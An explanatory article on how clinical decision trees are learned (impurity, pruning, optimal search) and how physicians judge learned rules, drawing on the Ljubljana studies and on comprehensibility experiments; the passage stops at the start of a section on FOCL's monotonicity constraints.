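# Interpretable clinical decision trees: why physicians accept learned rules that they only partly understand

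## What is a clinical decision tree, and how is it learned from patient records?

A clinical decision tree sorts patients into groups with a short series of yes-or-no questions and gives each group a prediction, such as a 10 per cent risk of death. A computer program learns the questions from the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known. The tree fits on one page, and a physician can work through it at the bedside using only the patient's test results. The physician may understand why the first questions are there but not the last ones, and still accept the whole tree. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on how the program found the questions.

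Clinical decision trees can be used for diagnosis or prognosis. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (TRIPOD) distinguishes the two by time. A diagnostic prediction concerns a disease the patient may have now, and a prognostic one concerns an event that may happen within a set period. *Individual Prognosis of Symptom Burden and Functioning in Chronic Diseases* notes that Hippocrates stressed prognosis at a time when physicians had few effective treatments and their main task was to foresee the course of an illness.

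Each question in a tree is called a split because it divides the patients who reach it. The root is the first split, which every patient meets. A leaf is an end point, where a group of patients receives one prediction. The depth of a tree is the number of splits on its longest path from root to leaf, as formally defined in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026). *Predictive Value of the CURB-65, MuLBSTA, Pneumonia Severity Index Scores* includes a small tree for patients with diabetes and COVID-19. Its root splits patients by the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell, at a threshold of 14. Patients at or above 14 are then split by their level of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases, at a threshold of 370. All five patients above both thresholds died, though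 five patients are weak evidence for a death rate of 100 per cent. Another leaf contains 42 patients, 58 per cent of the cohort, all of whom survived.

An invented example is easier to take apart. A hospital has records of 400 patients with a severe infection, of whom 80 died within 30 days, and a program learns this tree from them:

```
All patients: 400, of whom 80 died (20%)
|
|-- Urea 10 mmol/L or less: 300, 30 died (10%)                 [leaf]
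|
|-- Urea above 10 mmol/L: 100, 50 died (50%)
    |
    |-- Systolic pressure below 100 mmHg: 60, 34 died (57%)    [leaf]
    |
    |-- Systolic pressure 100 mmHg or more: 40, 16 died (40%)
        |
        |-- Potassium 4.4 mmol/L or less: 12, 3 died (25%)     [leaf]
        |
        |-- Potassium above 4.4 mmol/L: 28, 13 died (46%)      [leaf]
```

The same tree can be written as a decision list, a series of if-then rules tried in order until one applies. If urea is 10 or less, the risk is 10 per cent; otherwise, if systolic pressure is below 100, it is 57 per cent; otherwise, if potassium is 4.4 or less, it is 25 per cent; otherwise it is 46 per cent. The rules are short because one side of every split is a leaf. Trees that branch further on both sides of a split need longer rules. C4.5, a tree-learning program of the 1990s, converts its trees into if-then rules and uses each rule's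 accuracy to decide their order, according to *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the programming library scikit-learn.

### Greedy learning

Most tree-learning programs are greedy, meaning that at each point they choose the split that looks best for the patients at hand and never revise it. The approach dates from the 1960s, and its best-known version is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984.

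The program starts with all 400 patients and lists the candidate splits. A variable with two values, such as whether the patient has diabetes, gives one candidate, while a measurement can give many. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) describes the usual method for measurements, which is to sort the values in the data and place a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbours. If one patient in the example had a urea of 9.8 and the next higher value was 10.2, then 10 becomes a candidate threshold. That number comes from a gap between two patients at this hospital, not from medical knowledge. With 20 measurements on 400 patients, there can be as many as 7,980 candidates for the root alone.

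To compare the candidates the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is the Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. With two outcomes, and a share p of patients who died, it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

It equals the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, give patients with different outcomes. A group in which everyone survived has an impurity of 0, and an even mixture has 0.5, the maximum for two outcomes. For each candidate the program works out the impurity on both sides and averages the two figures, weighting each by its number of patients. Then it keeps the candidate with the lowest average. For the urea split the sums are:

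- before the split: 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32
- urea above 10, 100 patients: 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50
- urea 10 or less, 300 patients: 1 − 0.1² − 0.9² = 0.18
- weighted average: (100 × 0.50 + 300 × 0.18) / 400 = 0.26
- gain: 0.32 − 0.26 = 0.06

No other candidate lowers the impurity as much, so urea becomes the root. The program then repeats the procedure inside each branch, using only that branch's patients. Among the 100 patients with high urea, the best split is at a systolic pressure of 100, which lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.487. Among the 40 of these patients whose pressure is 100 or more, the best split is at a potassium of 4.4, which lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.461. We assume that the program finds no split worth keeping in the other two groups.

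Within its own small group, the potassium split gains 0.019, more than the 0.013 that the blood pressure split gains in its group. Averaged over all 400 patients, however, the gains are 0.06 for urea, 0.0033 for blood pressure and 0.0019 for potassium. The urea split at the root therefore gains about thirty times as much as the potassium split at the end, although the two look alike in the printed tree.

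In scikit-learn, a branch stops growing when it reaches a maximum depth, when its group has fewer patients than a set minimum, or when only one patient is left. The manual suggests starting with a minimum of five patients per leaf, and notes that each extra level doubles the number of patients needed to fill the tree. The example tree stops at a depth of three. Its leaf of 12 patients meets a minimum of five, but a minimum of 20 would have ruled out the potassium split and given the physician a different tree.

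The program uses impurity because counting wrong predictions can miss a useful question. In the example, if the program predicts survival for all 400 patients, it makes 80 errors. After the urea split, it makes 30 errors in the low-urea group and 50 in the high-urea group, whichever outcome it predicts for the high-urea group, so the total is still 80. By error count, the most informative question in the tree gains nothing. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 109 datasets. Greedy trees that used Gini impurity or similar curved measures were significantly more accurate on new cases than greedy trees that minimised errors directly.

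When a decision tree splits on a continuous measurement, it cuts the measurement into categories, and it picks the cut by testing several on the data. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide for medical researchers, advises against both practices, the first because it discards information. For example, a patient with a urea of 9.9 gets a risk of 10 per cent, and a patient with 10.1 gets at least 25 per cent.

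### Pruning

A program that grows a tree freely will keep splitting until it is fitting the accidents of its own data. Pruning removes lower splits that are not expected to improve prediction on new patients. In the CART version, the program assigns each tree a cost:

cost = total impurity of the leaves + α × number of leaves

Here α is a penalty per leaf. A split survives only if it lowers the impurity by more than the total penalty for the leaves it adds. The program removes the weakest split first, then reassesses those that remain. In the example, any α above 0.0019 removes the potassium split, any α above 0.0033 also removes the blood pressure split, and the urea split remains until α reaches 0.06. Researchers commonly set α by cross-validation. They hold out a fifth of the patients, learn trees from the rest at several values of α, check the predictions on the held-out fifth, and repeat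 until each fifth has been held out once.

The result of pruning also depends on which measure of error it uses. The traditional formula uses the rate of wrong predictions, while scikit-learn uses impurity by default. Fewer than half the patients died on either side of the potassium split, so both leaves predict survival and the number of errors stays at 16. The split changes only the stated risk, from 40 per cent to 25 or 46 per cent. Under the traditional formula, any positive penalty per leaf would therefore remove it. A physician reading the tree cannot tell which of these settings kept the potassium question.

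### Searching the whole tree

A greedy program picks urea at the root without checking whether a weaker first split would allow much better ones below it. Because it judges one split at a time, it tends to miss pairs of variables that are informative only together. Optimal-tree methods search for the best complete tree within a size limit, usually the one that minimizes the number of errors plus a penalty for each split. For a given root, the best tree of depth three consists of the best tree of depth two for the patients on each side, so a program can try every root and solve the two smaller problems each time. This is feasible mostly because the program can skip much of the work. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes the main method, branch and bound, in which the program keeps a lower limit on the errors that any tree beginning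 with a given split could make, and drops the split once that limit is worse than a result it already has. Programs also store solved problems for reuse, since splitting on urea and then blood pressure yields the same four groups as the reverse order. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, merge patients with identical records into one weighted record, which made the search up to 121 times faster on their data.

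The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, and Kiossou and colleagues put the practical limit of an exact search on continuous measurements at a depth of three or four. Much recent work therefore concerns the order of the search. In 2026, van der Linden and colleagues compared 18 search orders, and the best one gave better trees than earlier optimal methods when the search stopped early. Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT programs search fully near the root, where greedy choices do the most harm, and greedily near the leaves. They run over 100 times faster than a complete search, with negligible loss of accuracy.

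In the 2024 comparison on 109 datasets, the extra search made optimal trees more accurate than CART trees on new cases, by 1.3 percentage points at a depth limit of three, 1.6 at four and 1.7 at five. With no depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. The difference in size probably matters more to a physician, since a tree with 100 leaves is too large to read in practice. Breiman himself gave trees an "A+" for interpretability and a lower mark for prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that the lower mark applies to CART rather than to trees in general, because CART optimises no overall objective and a better tree of the same size may exist.

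*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that an "optimal" tree is optimal only for the data that produced it, and that several trees can tie for best, so different programs may return different ones. The search uses no medical knowledge. A program that minimises errors with a penalty for each split would never return the potassium split in the example, because that split corrects no error, but it could well return some other last split that is just as puzzling.

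### Four kinds of understanding

To say that a physician "understands" a tree can mean at least four things, and they come apart.

Following a path through the tree is the easiest. Anyone who can read the tree will arrive at 25 per cent for a patient with a urea of 14, a systolic pressure of 118 and a potassium of 4.0. Computer scientists call this simulatability, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines as a person's ability to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. The paper limits the depth of its decision trees to preserve simulatability.

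The finished tree doesn't show how it was built, so understanding one is separate from understanding the other. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency of the training algorithm from transparency of the finished model for much the same reason. To build the tree, the program tried thousands of thresholds, chose among them by impurity, and used a stopping rule and a penalty per leaf to decide where the tree ends. Knowing this affects how seriously to take an odd threshold. In a group of 40 patients with 20 measurements each, for example, a potassium threshold of 4.4 was chosen from up to 780 candidates.

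Both of those concern the model, whereas knowing why a split predicts death requires understanding the disease. Urea rises when the kidneys fail or receive too little blood, which explains why patients with high urea die more often. For any split below the root, the explanation has to fit the patients who reach it. A physician would have to explain why a potassium level of 4.4, well inside the normal range, separates patients with high urea whose blood pressure has not fallen, and not just why potassium can matter in severe illness. The physician could invent an explanation, such as that higher potassium might mean worse kidneys, but could also have invented one for the opposite result.

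The last kind is knowing whether the split is causal, that is, whether changing the variable would change the outcome. Prediction does not require it. Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's probability of an outcome from variables that may or may not be its causes, as Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) wrote in *Precision psychiatry* in reply to critics who had called non-causal models potentially harmful. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* states that any variable that improves a model's predictions is useful, whatever its causal role. According to the step-by-step guide to prediction models, non-causal predictors are acceptable but may predict less well in other settings, so even someone who only wants predictions has some reason to care whether a split is causal.

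It is a mistake to read a tree as advice about treatment. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* gives the example of a formula for the risk of kidney failure that includes the albumin-creatinine ratio, a urine test. If a physician lowers a patient's ratio and puts the new value into the formula, the lower risk it gives is probably wrong. Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, found a similar problem in heart failure. They trained a regression model, not a tree, on 877 patients who had received the drug spironolactone, to predict who would improve. It predicted well, but further analysis suggested that it had mainly identified patients who would do well on either the drug or placebo.

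A physician who reads the example tree is in roughly this position:

| Split | Can follow it | Knows how the program chose it | Knows why it predicts | Knows whether it is causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urea above 10 | Yes | Only if someone explains | Yes: a sign of failing kidneys or poor blood flow | Largely: more a marker than a cause |
| Systolic pressure below 100 | Yes | Only if someone explains | Yes: a sign of shock | In part: low pressure starves organs, but a drug that raises it may not lower the risk to match |
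| Potassium above 4.4 | Yes | Only if someone explains | No | No |

The first column has the same entry in every row, and that entry is what people usually mean when they call trees interpretable. *Machine learning decision tree models for multiclass classification of prognosis*, on survival after palliative radiotherapy, concludes that its trees help clinicians understand how a prediction is reached. A 2026 review, *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, calls tree structure "intuitive and readily interpretable" because clinicians can follow the branches at the point of care, although the one tree study it found had data on only 21 infections.

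Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit*. They write that checking a tree against clinical reasoning is "straightforward for clinicians", because clinicians don't need to understand the modelling behind it. In their own study, that modelling involves growing many forests of trees on trial data, using them to measure how similar patients are, and grouping the patients by similarity. They then fit one small tree to describe the groups, and this is the tree clinicians see.

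Their claim depends on knowing why the tree's splits predict outcomes, not on knowing how the tree was built. That is reasonable for urea and blood pressure, because a physician can compare those splits with clinical reasoning. No such reasoning is available for the potassium split, so a reader can honestly say at most that nothing they know contradicts it.

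## What do physicians recognise in a learned tree?

Computer scientists in Ljubljana, Slovenia, began showing learned trees to physicians in the 1980s, and their papers are a good early record of how the physicians reacted. The physicians mostly recognised the variables at the top of a tree. They complained mainly that the tree used too few variables, which is a different problem from a final split that nobody can explain.

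### The Ljubljana studies

The work began in 1982 with a problem from Ljubljana's Institute of Oncology. As Kononenko recalls in *Early Machine Learning Research in Ljubljana* (2018), the institute supplied records of 339 cancer patients whose original tumour lay in one of 22 parts of the body. The task was to identify that part from the patient's age and sex, the grade of the tumour and the places it had spread to. Expert physicians got 42 per cent right. ID3, a tree-learning program from 1979, got less than 40 per cent. The Ljubljana group then wrote its own tree learner, Assistant, which reached 44 per cent, and tried a simple statistical method called naive Bayes, which eventually reached 50 per cent.

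Kononenko warns that the comparison is biased against the physicians. They could use only the recorded variables, but in practice they also know things about a patient that are hard to put in a table. The programs had little data to learn from, with 339 patients across 22 sites, or about 15 per site. The group had found that the lower levels of ID3's trees rested on too few patients to be reliable, so it added a form of pruning to Assistant.

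In the earliest tests, naive Bayes only matched Assistant, but its formula was still missing a term. The group recommended Assistant's trees because they were transparent and a statistical method supposedly was not, but physicians turned out to disagree.

Kononenko's *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis* (2001), which summarises what physicians had said by then, reports that the variables in a tree, especially the top ones, often corresponded directly to the expert's own knowledge. Pruning is meant to remove the least trustworthy splits, but it also made the trees less acceptable to physicians. It left only a few variables on each path from root to leaf, and in many cases the physicians felt that such a tree described the diagnoses very poorly.

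The same overview also discusses a program called LFC (lookahead feature construction), which can put a whole logical expression into one split, such as "fever and no cough, or age over 60". Some of these expressions matched real medical concepts, but Kononenko found that those on the lower levels of the tree were often very specific and usually meaningless.

The most detailed account of a physician's reaction concerns sports injuries. In *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification* (1997), Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues trained several programs on the records of 118 patients, with 49 variables and 30 possible diagnoses, and asked an expert physician to assess the results. Two of the programs were versions of Assistant that differed only in how they chose splits. Assistant-I used information gain, which measures the fall in impurity much as the Gini formula does, and Assistant-R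 used a method called ReliefF. The expert called the Assistant-I tree "non-logical", but said the Assistant-R trees reproduced what he knew about the most important variables and the logical relations between them.

The two versions differed much less in accuracy than in the expert's opinion of them. Assistant-I got 58 per cent of the test diagnoses right and Assistant-R 63 per cent, and both figures varied by about six points between random divisions of the data. A physician can evidently find one tree sensible and another absurd even when they predict about equally well.

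He did not much like either kind of tree, though, because he thought both ignored significant information about the patient. A balanced tree with 26 leaves, the average size for Assistant-R, classifies each patient with about five questions, while the clinic had recorded 49 variables. Zelič and colleagues partly blamed the number of diagnoses. Eleven of the 30 had only one patient each, and no program can learn to describe an injury from one example. This was also one man's opinion, and probably not a detached one, since the project's expert had also written diagnostic rules for the system.

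Kukar, Kononenko and Silvester (1996), in *Machine Learning in Prognosis of the Femoral-Neck Fracture Recovery*, compared six methods for predicting how patients recover from a fracture just below the ball of the hip joint. They judged Assistant-R and a variant of naive Bayes the most suitable for their combination of accuracy and ability to explain. Kononenko's overview cites this study, among others, as confirmation that trees grown with ReliefF have a more "human-like" structure. That may well be true, but Kononenko developed ReliefF, and "human-like" is an impression that is hard to measure. A familiar variable at the root of a tree is weak evidence in any case, because the same overview treats such a variable as support for a traditional map linking fingertips to internal organs.

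### How ReliefF chooses a split

ReliefF can catch the pairs of variables that a greedy program tends to miss, because it scores each variable in the context of the others. It works roughly like this:

1. Pick a patient.
2. Find the k most similar patients with the same outcome, and the k most similar with a different outcome. All the variables count towards similarity.
3. Lower a variable's score if it differs between the patient and the neighbours with the same outcome. Raise the score if it differs between the patient and the neighbours with another outcome.
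4. Repeat for many patients and average the results.

For a yes-or-no variable, a difference is either 0 or 1, so the final score is

score = (average difference from neighbours with another outcome) − (average difference from neighbours with the same outcome)

The original version, Relief, used a single neighbour of each kind, which made it sensitive to errors in the data. ReliefF fixed this by using k neighbours, and it also handles missing values and more than two outcomes.

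Suppose that 100 patients receive a transplant, and that complications occur whenever the donor and the recipient differ on some blood marker:

| Donor's marker | Recipient's marker | Patients | With complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Positive | Negative | 25 | 25 |
| Negative | Positive | 25 | 25 |
| Negative | Negative | 25 | 0 |

Half the patients have complications whether their donor is positive or negative, so splitting on the donor's marker gives no gain on the Gini measure. Splitting on the recipient's marker gives none either. A greedy program would instead split on any irrelevant variable that happened to show a small gain.

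ReliefF would detect both markers. For a patient with both markers positive, the most similar patients without complications also have both positive. The most similar patients with complications differ on exactly one marker, which is the donor's about half the time and the other marker otherwise. Each marker therefore scores about 0.5, while an irrelevant variable scores about 0. Once the program puts either marker at the root of the tree, the other separates the patients perfectly.

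Zelič and colleagues attribute the expert's approval to ReliefF's ability to judge variables that depend on each other. This is a reasonable guess, because physicians learn early that a test result means different things in different patients, and a program that ignores such relations is likely to order variables in a way that looks odd to them. However, ReliefF does not address the shortage of patients near the leaves.

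### Adding up the evidence

Naive Bayes starts from the overall frequency of an outcome and adjusts it once for each variable. It is "naive" because it assumes that the variables are independent among patients with the same outcome.

The invented hospital from the previous section can serve again. Overall 20 per cent of its patients died, but 50 per cent of those with high urea did, so high urea multiplies the score for death by 2.5. Suppose that 30 per cent of all patients with low blood pressure died, which gives a factor of 1.5, and 18 per cent of all patients with a potassium of 4.4 or less, which gives 0.9. A patient with all three findings gets

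- for death: 0.2 × 2.5 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.675
- for survival, by the same method: 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.875 × 1.025 = 0.448

Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a 60 per cent risk of death. The tree gives this patient a 57 per cent risk without using potassium.

Kononenko's group turned the multiplication into a sum by taking logarithms. With base 2 the units are bits. High urea then contributes +1.32 bits towards death, low blood pressure +0.58 and the potassium result −0.15. A physician can read the contributions as a list of evidence for and against. Kononenko's overview prints such a list for one patient with a hip fracture, for whom the program correctly predicted a recovery without complications. The largest entries were these:

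| Finding | Bits towards "no complications" |
|---|---|
| Joint replacement together with anticoagulant drugs | +0.63 |
| State of health before the injury: "other" | +0.52 |
| More than 10 days between injury and operation | +0.42 |
| Examination within 6 hours, and 4 to 5 weeks in hospital | +0.21 |
| Antibiotics to prevent infection | −0.32 |
| Garden type III fracture | −0.30 |
| Female | −0.19 |
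| Pauwels type III fracture | −0.14 |
| Seven smaller entries together | +0.15 |
| Total | +0.98 |

(Garden and Pauwels are two ways of grading these fractures. The two entries that combine findings come from the "semi-naive" variant, which looks for values that depend on each other and treats them as one.)

Physicians rated the explanations from naive Bayes very highly and told the researchers that they diagnose in much the same way, by summing up the evidence on each side. The sports-injury expert agreed, and he liked that the method used every available variable. In a comparison table, Kononenko rates decision trees "very good" for transparency and "good" for explanations, and rates naive Bayes "good" for transparency and "very good" for explanations. Naive Bayes also beat the six other methods in accuracy on five of eight medical datasets, perhaps because physicians tend to define variables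 that are fairly independent.

It's less clear that the physicians understood these explanations any better. In the table, waiting more than ten days for the operation counts in favour of a smooth recovery, though most surgeons would expect the reverse. Preventive antibiotics count against it, possibly because they went to patients who were already at higher risk. A physician might well have objected if either variable had decided which branch of a tree a patient followed, but it is easy to overlook as one line among fifteen. A method that spreads its decision over many small entries can contain as many puzzling elements as a tree.

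### Describing a disease and telling it apart

The physicians who found trees too sparse wanted something that tree-learning programs are not designed to produce. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) explain the difference using a distinction drawn in 1983 by Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of rule learning. A discriminative description lists only the features needed to tell one class from another, while a characteristic description lists the features typical of the class. In their example, a trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from all other animals, but someone who knew only that would not know that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears.

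Measles can be described in both ways:

- Discriminative: if there are small white spots on the inside of the cheeks, it is measles.
- Characteristic: if it is measles, there is usually a high fever, a cough, a runny nose and red eyes, often white spots inside the cheeks, and then a rash that starts on the face and spreads downwards.

The discriminative rule infers the disease from a sign, while the characteristic rule describes the signs the disease produces. A physician who sees the spots can diagnose measles from them alone. But a medical student who had learned only the discriminative rule would not know what measles looks like, and would miss patients whose spots never appeared or had already faded.

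Whether a feature discriminates also depends on the alternatives. Fever is enough to separate measles patients from people with broken wrists, but not from patients with rubella, who often have a fever too. A tree-learning program keeps a split only if the split separates the outcomes among the patients who reach it. If every patient in the records has a fever, fever will not appear in the tree, however typical it is of the disease.

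This partly explains why last splits look odd. The earlier splits have already sorted patients by the features a physician would think of first. In the invented hospital, the potassium split applies only to patients with high urea and preserved blood pressure. No textbook would list a potassium above 4.4 as typical of a fatal infection, but a feature doesn't have to be typical to be useful in a discriminative rule. A last split's absence from the textbook picture is therefore only weak evidence against it. The split could still be an accident of the data, and the tree would look the same either way.

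Researchers have tried to give physicians some of the information that a learned tree leaves out. Zelič and colleagues suggested growing a separate tree for each diagnosis, to distinguish it from all the others, in the hope of describing each one better. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Gamberger and Lavrač left the learned rule unchanged and printed "supporting factors" beside it. These are variables the rule doesn't use that also differ clearly between the classes. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors added.

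Another approach is to change the program to favour longer rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues applied this to a well-known dataset of mushrooms. The usual method learns that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous, which is true of all 2,160 such mushrooms in the data. The altered method learns a rule with five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a silky stalk, which is true of all 2,192 mushrooms that match it. The two rules are about equally good on these data, but the longer one reads more like a field guide entry.

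The distinction works better for diagnosis than for prognosis. Measles has a typical clinical picture, but patients who die within 30 days die for different reasons, so a characteristic description of them might not be very informative.

### Easy to follow and convincing

If physicians want longer descriptions, this conflicts with the usual advice to keep trees small. Much of the conflict disappears when "interpretable" is split into two properties, which different experiments have tested. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that predicts survival for every patient is highly comprehensible because it is so easy to apply, but it is not plausible because nobody would accept it.

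Small trees are easier to use. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 98 questions to 69 computer scientists and students, 52 of whom answered them all. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and fish, so that everyone knew the subject. The tasks included classifying an animal, saying which features would have to change to put it in another class, and finding an unusual property of a class, such as a bird being unable to fly.

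The depth of the leaf they had to reach slowed people down most. The number of leaves mattered less, mainly because a reader who follows one path can ignore the rest of the tree. But when respondents rated whole trees, their ratings closely followed the number of leaves, with a correlation of 0.97. Over 90 per cent found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10. They also preferred meaningful variable names to random ones.

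The type of question made a large difference to accuracy:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 98% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96% |
| Say what would have to change | 88% |
| Find an unusual property | 73% |

Classifying an animal is like working out a patient's risk at the bedside. Finding the unusual property is closer to using a tree to learn about a disease, and people got more than a quarter of these questions wrong even on small trees about animals. Data mining specialists answered 89 per cent correctly and students 64 per cent, so experience with trees helps, but most physicians have had none.

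Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a similar test on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules without branches. To rule out the effect of prior knowledge, they invented aliens with their own symptoms, medicines and favourite foods. Of 900 online workers, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

In an experiment by Lage and colleagues, each extra line in a decision set added about one second to people's response time, and each extra newly defined concept added about six. People were also slower when the rules named such a concept and defined it separately than when they stated the full condition in the line where it applied. Repeating the same term in several lines made little difference. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy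 before speed. Physicians already know what "shock" means, so they might process a named concept of that kind much faster than an unfamiliar one, but the experiment was designed to exclude such knowledge.

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked whether people believed the rules, which neither of the experiments above did. They showed online workers 158 pairs of rules, each pairing a short rule with a long one that covered a similar number of cases, and collected 1,002 judgments of which rule seemed more plausible. The table gives the rank correlation between the length of a rule and people's preference for it. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 would mean that people's preference for the longer rule always grew with the difference in length.

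| Subject of the rules | Correlation of preference with length |
|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Film ratings | −0.01 (not significant) |

People did not prefer short rules in any of the four subjects, and in two they preferred long ones. Misreading the word "and" may partly explain this. Adding a condition with "and" narrows a rule, but in ordinary speech "friends and colleagues" is a larger group than "friends". When Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions to screen out people who read it that way, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but fell only to 0.28 for mushrooms. The extra questions also removed many more participants (44 per cent in the mushroom task, up from 13 per cent), so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

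Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to last splits. For the film rules, they told participants how many films each rule covered and what share it got right. In one pair, one rule was right for 52 per cent of 995 films and the other for 53 per cent of 55 films. Preferences correlated with the percentage (0.24) but not significantly with the number of films. Physicians may take the number of cases into account better than online workers judging films. If they don't, a leaf labelled "25 per cent, 12 patients" will look about as trustworthy to them as one labelled "10 per cent, 300 patients".

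No physicians took part in any of these experiments. The closest evidence we have on them is an earlier study of students by Allahyari and Lavesson, which Fürnkranz and colleagues describe. The students found larger models more understandable when they knew something about the topic, and smaller ones when they did not. This fits the Ljubljana reports quite well, since someone who knows a disease notices what a short tree leaves out and a layperson doesn't. It is only one study, though, and its two topics differed in more than familiarity.

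### Later reviews by clinicians

Neurologists have since rated learned rules in an experiment, but more often a technical paper reports what one or a few clinicians thought of its trees. Three such papers report rather different opinions.

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Such networks are usually far too complicated for anyone to follow, so the researchers penalised any behaviour that a small decision tree could not imitate, and then printed the tree. One expert in treating sepsis looked at two of the trees. He found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its variables, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, all measure how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a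 low one. He found this counter-intuitive, and it led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

According to Wu and colleagues, the clinician approved of the variables chosen for the ventilation tree. His approval did not extend to the thresholds or to the way the splits combined, and the tree for death in hospital looked wrong in its combinations. Its odd branches may not have reflected the network's behaviour, since tree and network agreed on only 81 per cent of test cases for death in hospital, compared with 90 per cent for ventilation. One approval from one clinician is statistically compatible with anything from 2.5 to 100 per cent of clinicians approving.

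In the Netherlands, Zmudzki and Smeets (2023), in *Machine learning clinical decision support for interdisciplinary multimodal chronic musculoskeletal pain treatment*, grew trees for 13 outcomes of a ten-week rehabilitation programme, using records of 2,364 patients with chronic pain. They included trees so that clinicians could see the reasoning, but after the clinicians' review, Zmudzki and Smeets concluded that the trees gave no further insight into how the results arose. A reader could follow a path to a prediction, but each threshold depended on the splits above it, and none was useful as a general rule. One unusual profile did stand out, as patients with high anxiety and low depression tended to do well. This profile might prompt a clinician to work on a patient's specific fears.

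These trees may not have contained much insight to find. Their AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was between 0.53 and 0.60. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who improved above a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. When a tree predicts this badly, many of its splits are probably due to chance, and clinicians are right to see no insight in them.

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, asked whether it matters to physicians that a model is a readable tree. They trained a decision tree and a random forest to recognise an inflammatory form of fatty liver disease. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees and is too large to read. Eleven medical practitioners then assessed explanations of both models. Their assessments of the two did not differ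 significantly, and they found predictions slightly more useful and trustworthy when they had an explanation.

For both models, the practitioners saw the patient's data, a chart of how much each variable had raised or lowered the estimated risk, and a short text, but never a drawing of the tree. This format resembles the list of evidence for and against that physicians in Ljubljana had liked, and it hides most of the differences between a tree and a forest. The result is therefore little evidence of whether physicians value a tree they can read for themselves.

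Eleven people are also too few to rule out a real preference. If each had named the explanation they preferred, even nine of the eleven choosing the tree would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If three quarters of all practitioners preferred the tree, a study of this size would detect that preference only about one time in five.

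## Are physicians more willing to follow rules that agree with medical knowledge?

In the few experiments that have tested this, physicians were more willing to follow rules that matched what they already believed. The most detailed experiment, on dementia screening, included only two neurologists. They clearly preferred the rules that agreed with medical knowledge, but they gave even those low marks. One of the rules that passed the researchers' check would classify certain patients as healthy however badly they did on the test.

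### Wrong answers as signs of health

Early dementia is easy to miss. Most people with dementia don't see a physician about their memory until four years after the symptoms begin, according to *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997). Physicians screen for dementia with short questionnaires. The patient might give the date, recite the months backwards, or repeat a name and address learned a few minutes earlier. The physician adds up the errors and compares the total with a threshold.

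Pazzani and colleagues suspected that some of the questions were more informative than others. In earlier work they had tried several learning methods on the individual answers, together with the patient's age, sex and years of education. Every method beat the simple threshold and none was much better than the rest, so they preferred the ones that produce readable rules. Unfortunately the rules made little sense to neurologists. A rule-learning program called FOCL produced this decision list from the records of 300 patients:

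| Step | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 5 years of education, does not know the date, cannot name a nearby street | Normal |
| 2 | Needed more than 2 repetitions to learn the address, older than 86 | Normal |
| 3 | Over 9 years of education, fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address | Normal |
| 4 | Everyone else | Impaired |

A patient with 12 years of education who knows neither the date nor the street counts as normal under the first rule. If the same patient knew the date, that rule would no longer apply, and the list might well classify the patient as impaired. Four of the seven conditions count as evidence for the wrong diagnosis: the two wrong answers in the first rule, and the extra repetitions and old age in the second.

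### How FOCL enforces a direction

A monotonicity constraint is a requirement that a variable may count in one direction only. For example, more errors in recalling the address may raise the chance that a patient is impaired but never lower it. To see where the constraint comes in, it helps to know how FOCL builds a list:

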